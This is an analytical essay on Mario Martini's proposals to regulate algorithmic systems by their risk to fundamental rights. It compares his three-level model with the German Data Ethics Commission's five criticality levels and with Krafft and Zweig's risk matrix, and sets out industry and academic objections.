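# Mario Martini's proposal to regulate algorithmic systems according to their risk

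## The problem and the first proposals, 2017 to early 2019

Mario Martini is a German scholar of public law who has proposed that the legal duties on algorithmic systems should increase with the danger the systems pose to people's fundamental rights. He held professorships in Munich and Speyer before becoming professor of law and digitalisation at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich in 2024, according to the university's *Prof. Mario Martini*. He was also a member of the German federal government's Data Ethics Commission, an appointed expert body that reported in October 2019.

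The proposal rests on three works. The first is a journal article, Martini's *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (2017), or "Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order", which sets out interim findings from a project that the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection funded. The second is a book of some 400 pages, *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019). The third is an expert opinion dated 1 May 2019, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), or "Outlines of a control system for algorithm-based decision processes". Martini wrote it for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) and included large parts of the article and the book. By "algorithm-based decision process" he means both decisions that software takes alone and those that it prepares or supports but a human signs off. He chose the wide term because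 he thought the law did least to regulate software that only advises.

### Three dangers

The 2017 article opens with the concentration of power over markets and opinion. A platform with more data can better predict what its customers want, which brings it more customers and therefore more data. Network and scale effects speed this up. Martini argues that, at worst, a few data companies can keep new competitors out, steer public debate and watch people's behaviour closely.

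Algorithmic systems are also opaque. To check whether a decision was lawful, a person must know and understand the data behind it, the steps the software took and the weight it gave each criterion. Trade secrecy usually hides all of this. Systems that learn from data are even harder to check, because even the developers often cannot reconstruct why a neural network produced a particular result.

The third danger is discrimination. Profiling software applies group statistics to individuals, and the correlations it finds need not be causal. In Martini's example, someone who lives in Neukölln, a poorer district of Berlin, must expect worse credit terms than someone in Charlottenburg with exactly the same means. Once access to credit depends on such groupings, existing inequalities can harden.

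The evidence for these concerns was not very strong in 2017. The credit example rests on a newspaper article, and Martini concedes in his conclusion that fears of misuse were more widespread than actual violations of the law. He argued mostly from how the systems work. The systems' opacity partly explains the lack of evidence. As Martini notes in the 2019 opinion, OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected people's data to examine German credit scoring from outside, soon reached its limits because the data were too few and too uniform.

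### The gap in data protection law

The obvious source of protection was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Martini objects that the right covers only decisions made without any meaningful human contribution, and that even there it has wide exceptions, for instance where the person consents or a contract makes the automation necessary. Article 22 still applies if a clerk rubber-stamps the computer's result, but not if the clerk looks at a credit score and then really decides. Martini considers the score itself to be preparation for a decision rather than a decision.

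The duties to inform people have the same limit. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to disclose that it decides automatically and to explain the logic involved, but they refer back to Article 22, so the person whose loan a human refused on the strength of a score may never learn that software played a part. (The Court of Justice of the European Union later narrowed this gap. In December 2023 it held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.)

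Martini found a different gap in Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment, a documented analysis of possible harm, before they begin risky data processing. An organisation must consider risks to any of a person's rights and freedoms when it decides whether an assessment is required, but the assessment need only examine the consequences for the protection of personal data. A risk to someone's property or health can therefore trigger an assessment that does not have to examine that risk. The GDPR also does not require anyone to publish the result.

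Martini rejects extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions, though he calls the idea attractive at first sight. The article works as a prohibition, and he thinks a general ban on profiling would go too far. He prefers quality rules that would require the data and assumptions in a model to be statistically valid for the purpose, and the operator to be able to show that they are. He also has little faith in consent, because people say they value privacy but accept pages of terms without reading them. He therefore wants the law to protect data partly as a collective good, through duties that do not depend on each user being vigilant.

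### Before use

Martini sorts his instruments by when they take effect. The article covers prevention first, then controls during use, self-regulation, and remedies afterwards. *Regulating Algorithms* (2020), an English-language chapter, presents the same four parts but moves the code of conduct to the end.

Martini starts with labelling, because people cannot contest a decision without knowing that an algorithm was involved. He would extend the duty to label to all algorithm-based processes in sensitive fields and require simple visual symbols, arguing that people would not read another paragraph in a privacy notice. In 2019 he also proposed a traffic-light label, like those for energy efficiency, to show how deeply a system can affect fundamental rights.

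A label does not explain an individual decision, so Martini adds a duty to give reasons, in the form of a "digital package leaflet" that names the comparison groups, the parameters and the principles behind the result. Private parties in Germany do not normally have to explain why they turned someone down, and Martini does not want to change that in general. He justifies the exception by the particular errors that statistical software makes, above all treating a correlation as a cause. He would not require companies to publish their source code, which would expose trade secrets and, with a neural network, would explain little.

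In 2017 Martini discussed the impact assessment among the controls that apply while a system is in use. By 2019 he wanted providers of sensitive systems to complete it before putting the software on the market. He also wanted it to cover every legal interest at stake, not just data protection, and to be published, possibly in a public register. Such registers already exist for the risk analyses that drug makers submit for approval.

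### The case for and against official approval

The most intrusive instrument is a state examination that software must pass before anyone may use it. In 2017 Martini called this an "Algorithmen-TÜV", after the organisations that inspect cars in Germany. Examiners would check the program code, whether the data feed in correctly and, for learning systems, whether the training followed set standards. The argument for the examination is that if individuals can neither understand nor control software that affects their place in society, someone with expertise should check it on their behalf.

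However, Martini argues that approval procedures load companies with paperwork and can hold back useful products, and in the 2019 opinion he concludes that they usually go further than necessary. In the article, he adds that software changes after approval, through updates or because it goes on learning, so a certificate describes a system that may no longer exist a few months later. This does not rule out requiring approval, but it means that approval alone can never be enough.

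He leaves room for it in three groups of systems:

- software that public authorities use to examine claims and allocate benefits, such as university places, social benefits and subsidies;
- applications that threaten serious harm to fundamental rights, especially to health, such as care robots;
- applications with considerable effects on areas that a free democracy depends on, such as elections and the formation of public opinion.

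The first group is narrower than it was in 2017, when Martini wanted prior checks to be mandatory, as a rule, for all software that authorities use. In 2019 he wrote that approval "can" be appropriate where authorities distribute benefits, and he did not comment on the change. The groups are also defined by different criteria. One depends on who uses the software and for what, another on how serious the harm is, and the last on the public importance of the field. Credit scoring, an example Martini uses repeatedly, is not among his illustrations for any of the groups. He relies instead on supervising credit scoring systems while they are running.

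### During use

Martini would require operators of learning software in sensitive fields to test its results before use and keep checking them afterwards. He borrows the basic idea from German pollution control law, under which a plant operator's duties continue after the permit is granted. In his example, a system that rates employees learns to predict an "outstanding" assessment from hours worked. Women work part-time far more often than men, so the system disadvantages them although nobody entered sex as a criterion. Operators would have to guard against this by selecting and controlling the training data. Martini also considers extending Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which covers only areas such as work, education and mass-market contracts, to algorithmic decisions in general. He hesitates because some claimants have abused the act to collect compensation.

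A risk management system continues the impact assessment over time. The operator records which predicted dangers have materialised and responds, for example by sending a suspicious decision to a human for review. Above a certain size and sensitivity, the operator would have to name a responsible person with training in statistics and computer science, similar to an insurance company's actuary. This person could be personally liable.

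Martini proposes two tools for state supervision. The first is control algorithms, which are programs that search another program's results for anomalies. They can show which factors carry the most weight and whether the system does what its operator says it does. The second is a test interface that would let the authority examine the version actually in use at any time. Martini thinks this matters most for credit scoring, where outsiders who suspect bias can hardly prove it.

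Martini would not extend access to the interface to consumer associations, although his client was their federation. He argues that deep tests could expose a company's secrets or disturb the running system, and that a single odd result proves little. Associations would instead have the right to make the authority carry out a test once they had shown signs of unlawful practice. Martini doubts that one national agency for algorithms is workable, given how German and EU law divide supervisory powers. He would leave the existing regulators in charge and give them a federal support unit with technical staff.

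All of this depends on records, so Martini wants operators to log how their software runs wherever it can do lasting damage. Because full logging can be extremely expensive for networked or learning systems, he offers a softer variant outside the most sensitive fields. Operators would decide how much to log, but would bear the burden of proof in court if the logs were missing or inadequate.

### A code of conduct, and remedies after the harm

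Martini says companies in the digital economy often use voluntary commitments as a fig leaf. His alternative borrows from German company law. Listed companies do not have to follow the national corporate governance code, but they must declare every year whether they do and give reasons for each departure, a principle known as "comply or explain". An "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex" would work the same way. A commission with members from consumer groups, industry, science and public administration would write the recommendations. Providers of sensitive software would publish an annual declaration and be fined if it was false. The weakness is that a company can meet its legal duty by openly declining to follow a recommendation and saying why, which leaves any punishment to the market. Martini admits that the corporate model has critics but considers the concept sound.

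Martini would ease the injured person's burden of proof in stages, along the lines that German courts and legislators developed for medical and product liability. The claimant would only have to present facts that make it more likely than not that an impermissible factor, such as sex, entered the decision. The operator would then have to rebut the presumption by producing the logs it is required to keep, proving adequate supervision or otherwise casting doubt on the causal link.

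Martini would reserve strict liability, which requires no fault, for very sensitive uses in which life or health is at stake. Care robots are the standard example. In 2017 he combined it with compulsory insurance, so that victims would not win claims against someone unable to pay.

Consumers rarely sue over small losses, such as paying slightly too much because of a biased score, even when thousands of people are affected. Martini would therefore let registered, non-profit consumer associations bring collective actions against unlawful algorithmic decisions. Competitors could send formal warnings, with fees capped so that sending them does not become a business in itself. A state-supported arbitration body would handle cases that do not need a court.

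### Which systems, which duties?

Nearly every instrument on this list applies only to "sensitive" software, only to systems that can do lasting damage, or only above a certain size. In a footnote to the 2017 article, Martini left these limits to lawmakers, who would have to specify both the fields and the threshold at which regulation begins.

Martini already wanted individual duties to vary by degree. The depth of the reasons owed to a person should match the risk of discrimination, the extent of logging should depend on the sensitivity and scale of the business model, and the burden on a company should reflect its size. One chapter of the book treats learning software as a "risk technology" and uses the law's established ways of managing risk as a blueprint. Martini's 2019 opinion refers to a discussion starting on page 257 of the book, where he wants the demands on a model's validity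 to rise with the reach of the decision and the damage it can do. But these scales each adjust a single duty and do not classify systems. A legislator who accepted all the proposals would still have to decide whether a film recommendation service, a credit agency and a university admissions office should all keep logs, publish an impact assessment and open an interface to the authorities, or only some of them, and where to set the threshold.

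## The 2019 model: thresholds, levels and duties

In part C of the 2019 opinion, Martini starts with the costs of regulation, which can be so high that running a system no longer pays. He therefore rejects a law that treats every operator alike. He thinks a duty should apply only where it is necessary to contain a real danger, so the legislature needs regulatory thresholds, the points at which a system is risky enough for a duty to apply. He considers finding these thresholds one of the legislature's most important and most difficult tasks in this field.

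The computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft share this principle. They wrote the other of the two opinions that vzbv commissioned in 2018. In the text that vzbv (2019) published, they argue that monitoring every system would take disproportionate effort and hold back innovation, and that the level of monitoring should depend on the consequences and risks for individuals and society.

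### Staff, turnover and reach

The simplest thresholds are numerical, and Martini examines three. The GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a record of their data processing unless, for example, they process data regularly or the processing puts people's rights at risk. He accepts that staff numbers give some idea of how much paperwork a company can bear. They also show how many employees a closure would affect, but not how much data the company processes or how sensitive the data are.

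Competition law often uses turnover thresholds, such as the 500 million euros in German merger control. Turnover roughly indicates how far a product has penetrated its market, but it works less well for digital services that people get in exchange for their data. Germany has therefore told its competition authorities to consider network effects and access to data as well. Martini's main objection to using turnover to regulate algorithms is that competition law protects markets, and a company's sales are a poor measure of how its software affects people. His example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political campaigns and threatened privacy on a large scale without billions in revenue. He would use turnover only to exempt small companies from rules that might stifle them.

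The number of people affected comes closer to what matters. France, for instance, imposes extra duties on platforms with more than five million visitors a month. But the number does not measure how likely a violation is or how badly it would hurt each person. Martini points out that millions of people use a calculator app that endangers nobody's rights, while a robot that works alongside humans and transports chemicals may be far more dangerous even if only 80 exist.

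### Fundamental-rights sensitivity

Under German constitutional law, the state has a duty to protect people's fundamental rights, including against private parties. Martini argues that if the purpose of algorithm law is to fulfil that duty, the threshold should depend mainly on how deeply a system can affect those rights. He calls this the system's fundamental-rights sensitivity. It also helps determine how far the state may restrict providers, who have rights too, among them property and the freedom to practise a trade. The more deeply a system affects other people's rights, the easier it is to justify restricting the provider's.

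Martini first asks whether a system affects a person's public, everyday social or private life. He treats this distinction as approximate, since the spheres overlap and some conduct is sensitive precisely because it takes place in public. He then adds more specific factors.

One criterion is whether the system affects rights other than control over one's own data. Martini lists life and health, equal treatment, religion, expression, assembly, occupation, property and a fair trial. The state's duty to protect is strongest where a system has a lasting effect on these rights.

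Another test is whether the system can shut people out of an important area of life. Martini borrows it from a case about stadium bans, in which the Federal Constitutional Court considered when a private party must respect other people's right to equal treatment. It matters how important the service is in society and whether people depend on it because they have no equivalent alternative. Credit agencies meet both conditions. Someone with a poor SCHUFA rating will struggle to open a bank account, get a mobile phone contract or rent a flat, and the rating may rest on wrong data or a mix-up with a namesake. Martini sees a similar power in recruitment software, such as HireVue's, if it largely controls selection in part of the labour market. Where people can easily switch to an equivalent service, he sees less need for regulation and more room for personal responsibility.

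If a system uses data that the GDPR specially protects, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions or criminal convictions, Martini treats this as a strong sign that the system needs regulation. Data about children also count.

Martini concedes that the test of exclusion and social power offers little legal certainty, because operators, authorities and the people affected cannot easily tell in advance whether a system meets it. He therefore wants it to guide lawmakers in writing rules for particular sectors, or authorities in making judgements within limits set by parliament. A general clause covering every system "associated with risks to fundamental rights" would also be too vague. His approach is thus less predictable than a threshold based on the size of a company's workforce, which is a poor measure of danger but is known to the company.

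### The risk formula and its limits

To bring the factors together, Martini uses a standard definition of risk:

**risk = probability of harm × severity of harm**

Severity depends on the kind of harm and its extent. The kinds Martini lists include discrimination, damage that is hard to reverse (such as identity theft or a ruined reputation), decisions based on a comprehensive profile of a person, and new analyses that take data out of their original context. Extent covers the rights at stake, the amount of data, and how long and how often the system processes them. It also covers the number of people affected, which Martini had rejected only as a threshold on its own.

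As Martini describes it, an authority might apply the formula by giving one value to the possible harm and another to its probability, combining them, and comparing the result with thresholds the legislature had already set. However, he proposes no scale or cut-off, and he says that combining the values remains a matter of judgement. He thinks a purely quantitative threshold would hardly be enough, because someone must also decide whether the factors together reach a level that may itself be qualitative.

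This reluctance is reasonable because multiplication requires a common unit of severity, and it is not obvious how to compare ten thousand unjustified loan refusals with one patient injured by a robot. The probabilities are also uncertain because, as Martini stresses, lawmakers have to make forecasts about fast-changing technology. The formula identifies what an assessor must consider, but two careful assessors could still reach different results.

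To reduce this uncertainty, Martini wants the legislature to draw up a positive list of applications that need regulation and a negative list of those that do not, based on the general criteria and a review of particular sectors. He names ten fields as candidates for stricter rules, including health software, credit scoring, essential insurance, autonomous driving, decisions about employees, surveillance of public places and software that authorities use. Approval, impact assessments and strict liability would apply mainly in these fields. Lighter duties, such as labelling and access for tests, could apply more widely.

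*Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), a vzbv position paper dated one day after the opinion, adopts much of this scheme. It proposes criteria including fundamental-rights sensitivity, dependence on a service and the number of people affected, as well as positive and negative lists. But vzbv warns that lists can become outdated, because a system on the negative list may become more dangerous after an update or when someone uses it for a new purpose. If there were a well-founded suspicion of this, vzbv would require the provider or user to carry out an impact assessment, which could move the system into the regulated group.

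### Three levels and a possible downgrade

Martini finds a model for graduated duties in medicines law. Germany divides medicines into those that any shop may sell, those that only pharmacies may sell and those that require a prescription. Supermarkets can sell vitamin products, while a medicine with side effects may call for a pharmacist's advice or a doctor's supervision. The law classifies medicines by their active ingredients, but Martini notes that algorithms need a more complex set of criteria because they have so many uses.

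The evidence also differs, because clinical trials can measure a medicine's side effects, but no comparable trial shows how deeply a system affects equality or free expression. In *The Transformation of Risk Regulation*, Vargas and De Gregorio describe this as a wider change in EU digital policy, from assessing risk by science to assessing it by constitutional values. Martini's model takes the newer approach, so he can borrow from medicines law a way to attach duties to classes, but not a way to decide which class a system belongs in.

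In Martini's procedure, the legislature first defines a minimum threshold, and systems below it need no additional control. Here too he points to medicines law, under which homeopathic and traditional herbal remedies need only registration, not marketing approval.

For everything else, a state body estimates the risk of typical applications, such as scoring or data mining, and assigns each a sensitivity level. Martini suggests three levels: high, considerable and low. He wants the EU to develop the GDPR's impact assessment into the tool for assigning them. That leaves it somewhat unclear who would do what, because under the GDPR the organisation that processes the data writes the assessment, not the state.

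At the high level, the law could require certification or an external audit, a permanent interface for the authority, and reasons for decisions. At the low level, the operator might not have to publish a full impact assessment, keep logs or provide an interface. The text gives no such examples for the middle level.

An operator can then seek a downgrade by making its system safer. Martini lists several measures that could count:

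- verifiable anonymisation, or at least pseudonymisation, of large parts of the processing;
- synthetic data in place of personal data;
- strong encryption of certain data;
- doing without some or all specially protected data, or using differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to hide individuals.

Voluntary openness could also help an operator qualify for a lower level, for example if it publishes anonymised comparison groups or checks its data for discrimination more often than the law requires. The operator has to show that it deserves the lower level, and the downgrade takes effect only when the authority confirms it. Martini also wants noticeable penalties for companies that underrate their risk deliberately or through gross negligence.

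The downgrade rewards companies for building in protection from the start, but most of the listed measures reduce risks to personal data. Encryption does not stop a care robot from dropping a patient, and removing sex from the data does not stop a system from disadvantaging women through their working hours, as in Martini's own example. He criticised the GDPR's impact assessment for looking only at data protection, yet his list of safeguards has a similar focus. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise, since he describes lowering a system from "high" to "normal" sensitivity, and "normal" is not one of his three levels.

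Martini would let operators classify their own systems only where the foreseeable risks stay below a critical level and the system needs no close state supervision. Self-classification would save paperwork and allow a faster response when conditions change, but an operator that classified its system wrongly could face stricter liability, a less favourable burden of proof or sanctions. Because of the restriction, an operator must already know roughly how risky its system is before it may classify it, which makes the state's sorting of typical applications more important.

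A system that reaches a threshold would not automatically be subject to the duties. The authority would also have to assess the burden on the provider, which Martini calls a "reverse impact assessment". High costs, practical difficulties for a start-up or a danger to trade secrets could justify an exception.

### Who may fill in the details

A statute cannot list every application in advance, and any list will become outdated, so Martini considers letting the government fill in the details by regulation. Article 80 of Germany's constitution allows this if the statute sets the content, purpose and extent of the government's power. Parliament must itself make the decisions that are essential for fundamental rights. In pollution control law, an annex to a government regulation already lists the plants that need a permit. The waste water rules are even more detailed, with 57 annexes that range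 from household sewage to wool washing. A similar regulation could assign software applications to risk classes or exempt some of them from particular duties.

Martini concludes that the constitution forbids giving this job to an independent commission of experts, because only state bodies with an unbroken chain of democratic legitimation may make binding rules. For the same reason, a statute may not refer to a private industry standard "as amended from time to time", which would let the standards body change the law by itself. It may refer to one fixed version, since parliament then knows what it is adopting. Experts may also advise, and a commission of lawyers, engineers, ethicists and economists could propose exemptions, much as Germany's minimum wage commission makes proposals on pay, as long as the government remains free to decide.

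EU law has a similar arrangement. The European Commission can supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, and guidelines can explain vague terms. Martini considers EU law more important here than national law because the GDPR leaves Germany little room to add duties on data processing. Broader information duties, a wider impact assessment and compulsory risk management would mostly need EU legislation. Germany could still act alone on liability, discrimination and approval for medical software or care robots. Even where national rules are possible, he fears that companies would settle in member states with weaker rules.

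### Eleven applications

At the end of the opinion, Martini applies fifteen instruments to eleven typical applications, using a dash where an instrument does not apply. Seven instruments appear to cover all eleven applications, including film recommendations: labelling, information about the system's logic, wider protection against discrimination, control algorithms, the authorities' rights to information, an easier burden of proof and collective actions. Another two, warnings from competitors and the code of conduct, vary only for state systems. The remaining six distinguish more clearly between the applications.

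| Application | Reasons | Impact assessment | Approval before use | Risk management | Logging | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home devices | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Entertainment recommendations | no | no | no | no | possibly | no |
| Individual pricing | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rating portals | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Voice assistants | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
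| Facial recognition | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Applicant selection | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| State AI, such as predictive policing | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Medical systems | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Care robots | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Autonomous vehicles | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A company that uses software to select job applicants would have to assess the impact, manage the risks, keep logs and explain its decisions, but it would not need approval. A provider of facial recognition would need approval but would not have to give reasons for decisions. Care robots appear to be subject to all fifteen instruments. Strict liability would apply only to medical systems, care robots and autonomous vehicles, which fits Martini's view that it should primarily protect life and health. vzbv went further and demanded strict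 liability for operators of all relevant systems.

The table does not assign the applications to sensitivity levels, and it would be hard to add the levels. If duties accumulated from one level to the next, the more sensitive of two applications would have every duty of the other, but applicant selection and facial recognition each have a duty that the other lacks. This difference may be sensible, since a rejected applicant needs to know why, whereas facial recognition often only identifies someone. In that case, the duties depend on the type of danger as well as the level. The eleven applications do not include credit scoring, although Martini argues at length that regulating it is necessary.

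Martini warns that the ratings are provisional and can change with a system's design and with how widely and in what ways people use it. He offers the table as a sketch of a method. His warning is particularly relevant to facial recognition, which has a single column even though it can be used to unlock a phone or to search a crowd for a suspect.

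## The Data Ethics Commission's five levels, 2019 to 2021

Martini wrote the 2019 opinion while serving on the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), which the German federal government had appointed on 18 July 2018. The government gave the sixteen members a year to propose ethical standards and concrete recommendations on data, algorithmic decisions and artificial intelligence. They presented their report on 23 October 2019. It has 240 pages and 75 recommendations, 40 of them on algorithmic systems. The members regarded AI as one kind of algorithmic system, so their proposals also cover ordinary software.

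### From no special duties to a ban

The commission defines a system's potential for harm much as Martini defines risk, by combining the probability of harm with its severity. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the possible damage to each person and the number of people affected. It also includes damage to society, which can far exceed the sum of individual losses. Probability depends partly on the system's role in the decision and on whether its effects are reversible. Both can vary with the market power of the company that uses the system. The commission calls the result criticality and divides it into five levels.

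Level 1 covers applications with little or no potential for harm. These have to meet only the general quality requirements that also apply to products without algorithms. The report's example is the algorithm in a drinks machine. Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), a response from the association of Germany's digital industry, discusses this example and the one for level 2.

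Special regulation begins at level 2, for applications with some potential for harm. The law could require operators to publish an impact assessment, disclose information to the authorities and tell people more about how the system works. Authorities could carry out ex-post controls. The commission's example is an online shop that adjusts its prices to supply and demand but does not personalise them. The commission thinks such pricing usually has little potential for harm, but enough to justify regulation because it could hide discrimination. Operators would have to label their systems from level 2 upwards, and at any level where people might mistake a machine for a human.

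Level 3 covers systems with regular or clear potential for harm, and the commission thinks official approval before use can also be justified for them. Level 4 covers systems with serious potential for harm. The commission also wants supervisory authorities to be able to monitor these systems continuously through a live interface. Transparency duties could extend to publishing the factors in the calculation, their weights, the underlying data and the decision model.

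Level 5 covers applications whose potential for harm is unacceptable, and the commission calls for a full or partial ban on them. Elsewhere it demands action against uses of data that it considers ethically indefensible, such as total surveillance and the deliberate exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but it does not assign these uses to a level in its summary. The commission classifies the use of algorithms by public authorities as generally very sensitive and requires at least a comprehensive impact assessment.

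### How the model differs from Martini's

The commission's five levels differ from Martini's three mainly by adding a ban, since none of Martini's sensitivity levels prohibits a system. Martini also has a minimum threshold, and systems below it need no additional control, just like those at the commission's level 1. Between this exemption and the ban, the commission has three levels with increasing duties, the same number as Martini.

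The commission also sees a larger role for approval before use than Martini, who leaves room for it in only three groups of systems. It considers approval or another official check before use sensible for systems at levels 3 and 4 in general. A credit scoring system, which Martini would mainly supervise while it is running, might therefore need approval first if lawmakers placed it at level 3.

Each of the commission's levels adds duties to those of the level below, whereas the duties in Martini's table of applications do not accumulate. A cumulative scale is easier to understand, but it cannot easily give two sensitive systems different duties, as his table does for applicant selection and facial recognition. The commission partly avoids this problem by offering many duties only as examples, so lawmakers could still choose among them. However, this means a company cannot yet determine its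 duties from its level alone.

Martini and the commission largely agree on giving authorities continuous access. He would let the law require a permanent interface at his high level, and the commission wants one to be possible at level 4. They differ more on what the public should learn. Martini rejects compulsory publication of source code, partly to protect trade secrets. Publishing a decision model and its weights could reveal some of the same secrets, even without the code.

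Martini and the commission have very similar plans for supervision. Both would leave the existing authorities in charge of their own sectors. Martini would give these authorities a federal support unit with technical staff, while the commission proposes a nationwide "competence centre for algorithmic systems" with technical and regulatory experts. The commission also proposes advisory boards at the authorities to represent civil society and the companies concerned.

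The commission is less definite about liability than Martini. It wants a bank that uses an autonomous system to check creditworthiness to be liable at least as far as if an employee had done the work. It also thinks the law will very probably need changes to fault-based liability, new forms of strict liability, or both. It leaves open which products these rules should cover, whereas Martini's table had already named three for strict liability.

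Martini's downgrade for safer systems has no direct counterpart in the commission's summary. A safer design could still lower a system's level, because the probability of harm depends partly on the system's specific properties, but the commission does not describe how an operator would apply for a lower level or who would confirm it.

### Where the levels came from

Despite these similarities, the report may not have applied Martini's model. He was a member of the commission and completed his opinion in May 2019, before the report was published, but this does not show that he wrote the relevant parts of the report. By then he had been on the commission for more than nine months, so ideas could have passed from its discussions into his opinion as well as the other way.

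The best evidence for Martini's influence is the commission's choice of instruments. It suggests an "Algorithmic Accountability Codex" based on "comply or explain", and Martini had proposed an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex" on the same principle. His 2017 article included a code of conduct before the commission existed. Both he and the commission want operators to log how software runs if it can do lasting damage, and want a published impact assessment that covers more than data protection. They also prefer flexible rules to a wider prohibition under Article 22 of the GDPR, and consider extending discrimination law to automated decisions. Any one of these ideas could have come from someone else, but together they make it likely that Martini contributed to this part of the report. Some details differ. For example, he would include public administration in the body that writes the code,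 whereas the commission wants that body to be free of state influence.

The five-level structure has another possible source. *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig 2019) proposed a risk matrix with five regulatory classes in January 2019, more than three months before Martini completed his opinion. One axis shows how much harm a system could do to individuals and society, and the other shows how far people depend on its decisions, for instance because they cannot switch to another provider or challenge the result. A shop's system for recommending clothes scores low on both, since customers soon notice bad recommendations and can shop elsewhere.

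Krafft and Zweig also argue that an assessor must study the software together with its social setting. In their example, a survey found that 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra for their seats sat apart from their travel group, compared with 18 per cent on average across airlines. The harm to each passenger seems small, but the Royal Aeronautical Society found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the escape route, which can delay everyone. The commission similarly wants assessors to consider the whole "socio-technical system", including the people who develop and use it.

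The table shows the three models side by side. Its rows match the levels by order, so systems in the same row would not necessarily be equally dangerous.

| Data Ethics Commission | Krafft and Zweig | Martini |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: no special duties | Class 0: no technical requirements | Below the threshold: no additional control |
| Level 2: for example, impact assessment and ex-post controls | Class 1: constant monitoring of the system as a black box | Low: lighter duties |
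| Level 3: approval also possible | Class 2: checks on the system's goals | Considerable: no specific examples |
| Level 4: live interface and wider publication | Class 3: only systems that people can understand | High: for example, external audit and permanent interface |
| Level 5: full or partial ban | Class 4: no algorithmic decision systems | No equivalent |

The commission's scale has five levels, like Krafft and Zweig's, and the same lowest and highest levels. The highest is a ban, which Martini's model lacks. The duties at the middle levels are closer to Martini's. For instance, Krafft and Zweig would allow only understandable systems in class 3, while the commission relies on disclosure and official access at level 4. The commission may therefore have combined a structure like Krafft and Zweig's with instruments like Martini's, but this is an inference from the texts.

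vzbv could have passed on both sets of ideas. It had commissioned both opinions, and its head, Klaus Müller, sat on the commission. The principle of proportionate regulation was not new to vzbv in 2019 either, since Krafft and Zweig cite a vzbv paper of 2017 for it.

Accounts from the commission do not settle the matter. Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, described its work in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation. The members met for at least two days a month, heard outside experts and discussed drafts intensively at a retreat in July 2019, after both opinions had appeared. Lawyers outnumbered members from any other discipline, which may have favoured legal proposals like Martini's. But the members adopted the recommendations by consensus, and Hansen credits nobody in particular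 with the levels. Another member, the federal data protection commissioner Ulrich Kelber, also helped draft the report, according to his office's press release *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (BfDI, 2019). Martini therefore probably influenced the instruments, but the case for crediting him with the five levels is weak.

### Objections to a single scale

On the day the report appeared, Bitkom (2019) warned of a "Regulierungswut", or rage to regulate. In its longer response of April 2020, Bitkom accepts that regulation can depend on risk but argues that the commission's thresholds are too vague. It asks whether everything more dangerous than a drinks machine, the example of a harmless system, will need official control. It also considers it excessive to regulate ordinary dynamic pricing because of possible hidden discrimination.

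The criticism of the examples is partly fair. A drinks machine is so harmless that it does little to show where level 1 ends, and a company would learn more from a case just below the threshold. But Bitkom goes too far in arguing that even washing machines and vending machines would need regulation. The commission puts the drinks machine at level 1 because it needs no special measures.

Bitkom also finds levels 3 and 4 hard to tell apart. The commission distinguishes "regular or clear" from "serious" potential for harm, but these words alone would give an operator little certainty. The difference matters in practice because level 4 can require a live interface and publication of the decision model.

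A further objection is that developers write an algorithm for one field, adapt it for another and combine it with other programs. Bitkom therefore doubts that anyone can usefully classify it in advance. The commission's answer is to assess the whole system in its setting rather than the algorithm alone. This accounts for differences between uses, but an authority would still have to notice when a use changed and assess the system again.

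Bitkom would also compare each system with how people would decide without it. People make mistakes too, and software can reveal existing discrimination. This comparison is a useful addition to any risk assessment, since a system that makes some mistakes may still be better than the procedure it replaces. Controls are still needed, because a system that produces better results on average can still treat particular people unlawfully.

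Bitkom's own suggestion has three tiers. The law would expressly permit generally uncritical uses and prohibit generally critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. It would allow everything in between if the operator had adequate technical and organisational safeguards. It would treat uses covered by a code of conduct for their sector like uncritical ones. This is simpler than five levels, but most of the disputed systems would fall into the middle tier, where their treatment would depend largely on codes that the industry might help to write.

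Academics raised further doubts in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of first reactions. A professor of media, algorithms and society at Paderborn supported the risk-based approach but was not sure that five simple levels could capture differences in data, algorithms, context, users and people affected, and noted that the commission itself sets special requirements for courts and media platforms. An information systems researcher at Münster asked who would set the levels, whether the process would be democratically legitimate, and whether inspectors of a learning system should examine the algorithm or its data. The commission leaves it to the legislature to define the criteria and the test, which in principle answers the question of legitimacy, but its summary does not specify who would apply the test to each system.

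Researchers in the "KI-TÜV" project argued that a matrix separating the risks of the system itself from those of its application would work better than a single scale. A single level can hide this distinction. An opaque neural network that sorts holiday photos has a technical weakness that calls for better testing or explanation, but it has little effect on anyone's rights. A simple, fully documented rule that wrongly refuses social benefits can do great harm, which calls for legal checks and a way to appeal. A matrix would make the reason for a duty clearer, although lawmakers would still have to decide which combinations of risks justify which duties.

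### From recommendations to legislation

The commission's central legislative proposal was an EU regulation for algorithmic systems, with general rules based on criticality and more specific rules for each sector. The German government therefore could not carry out the plan alone. Martini had also considered EU law more important than national law. vzbv's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020) set out tasks for the government based on the report, at both national and European level.

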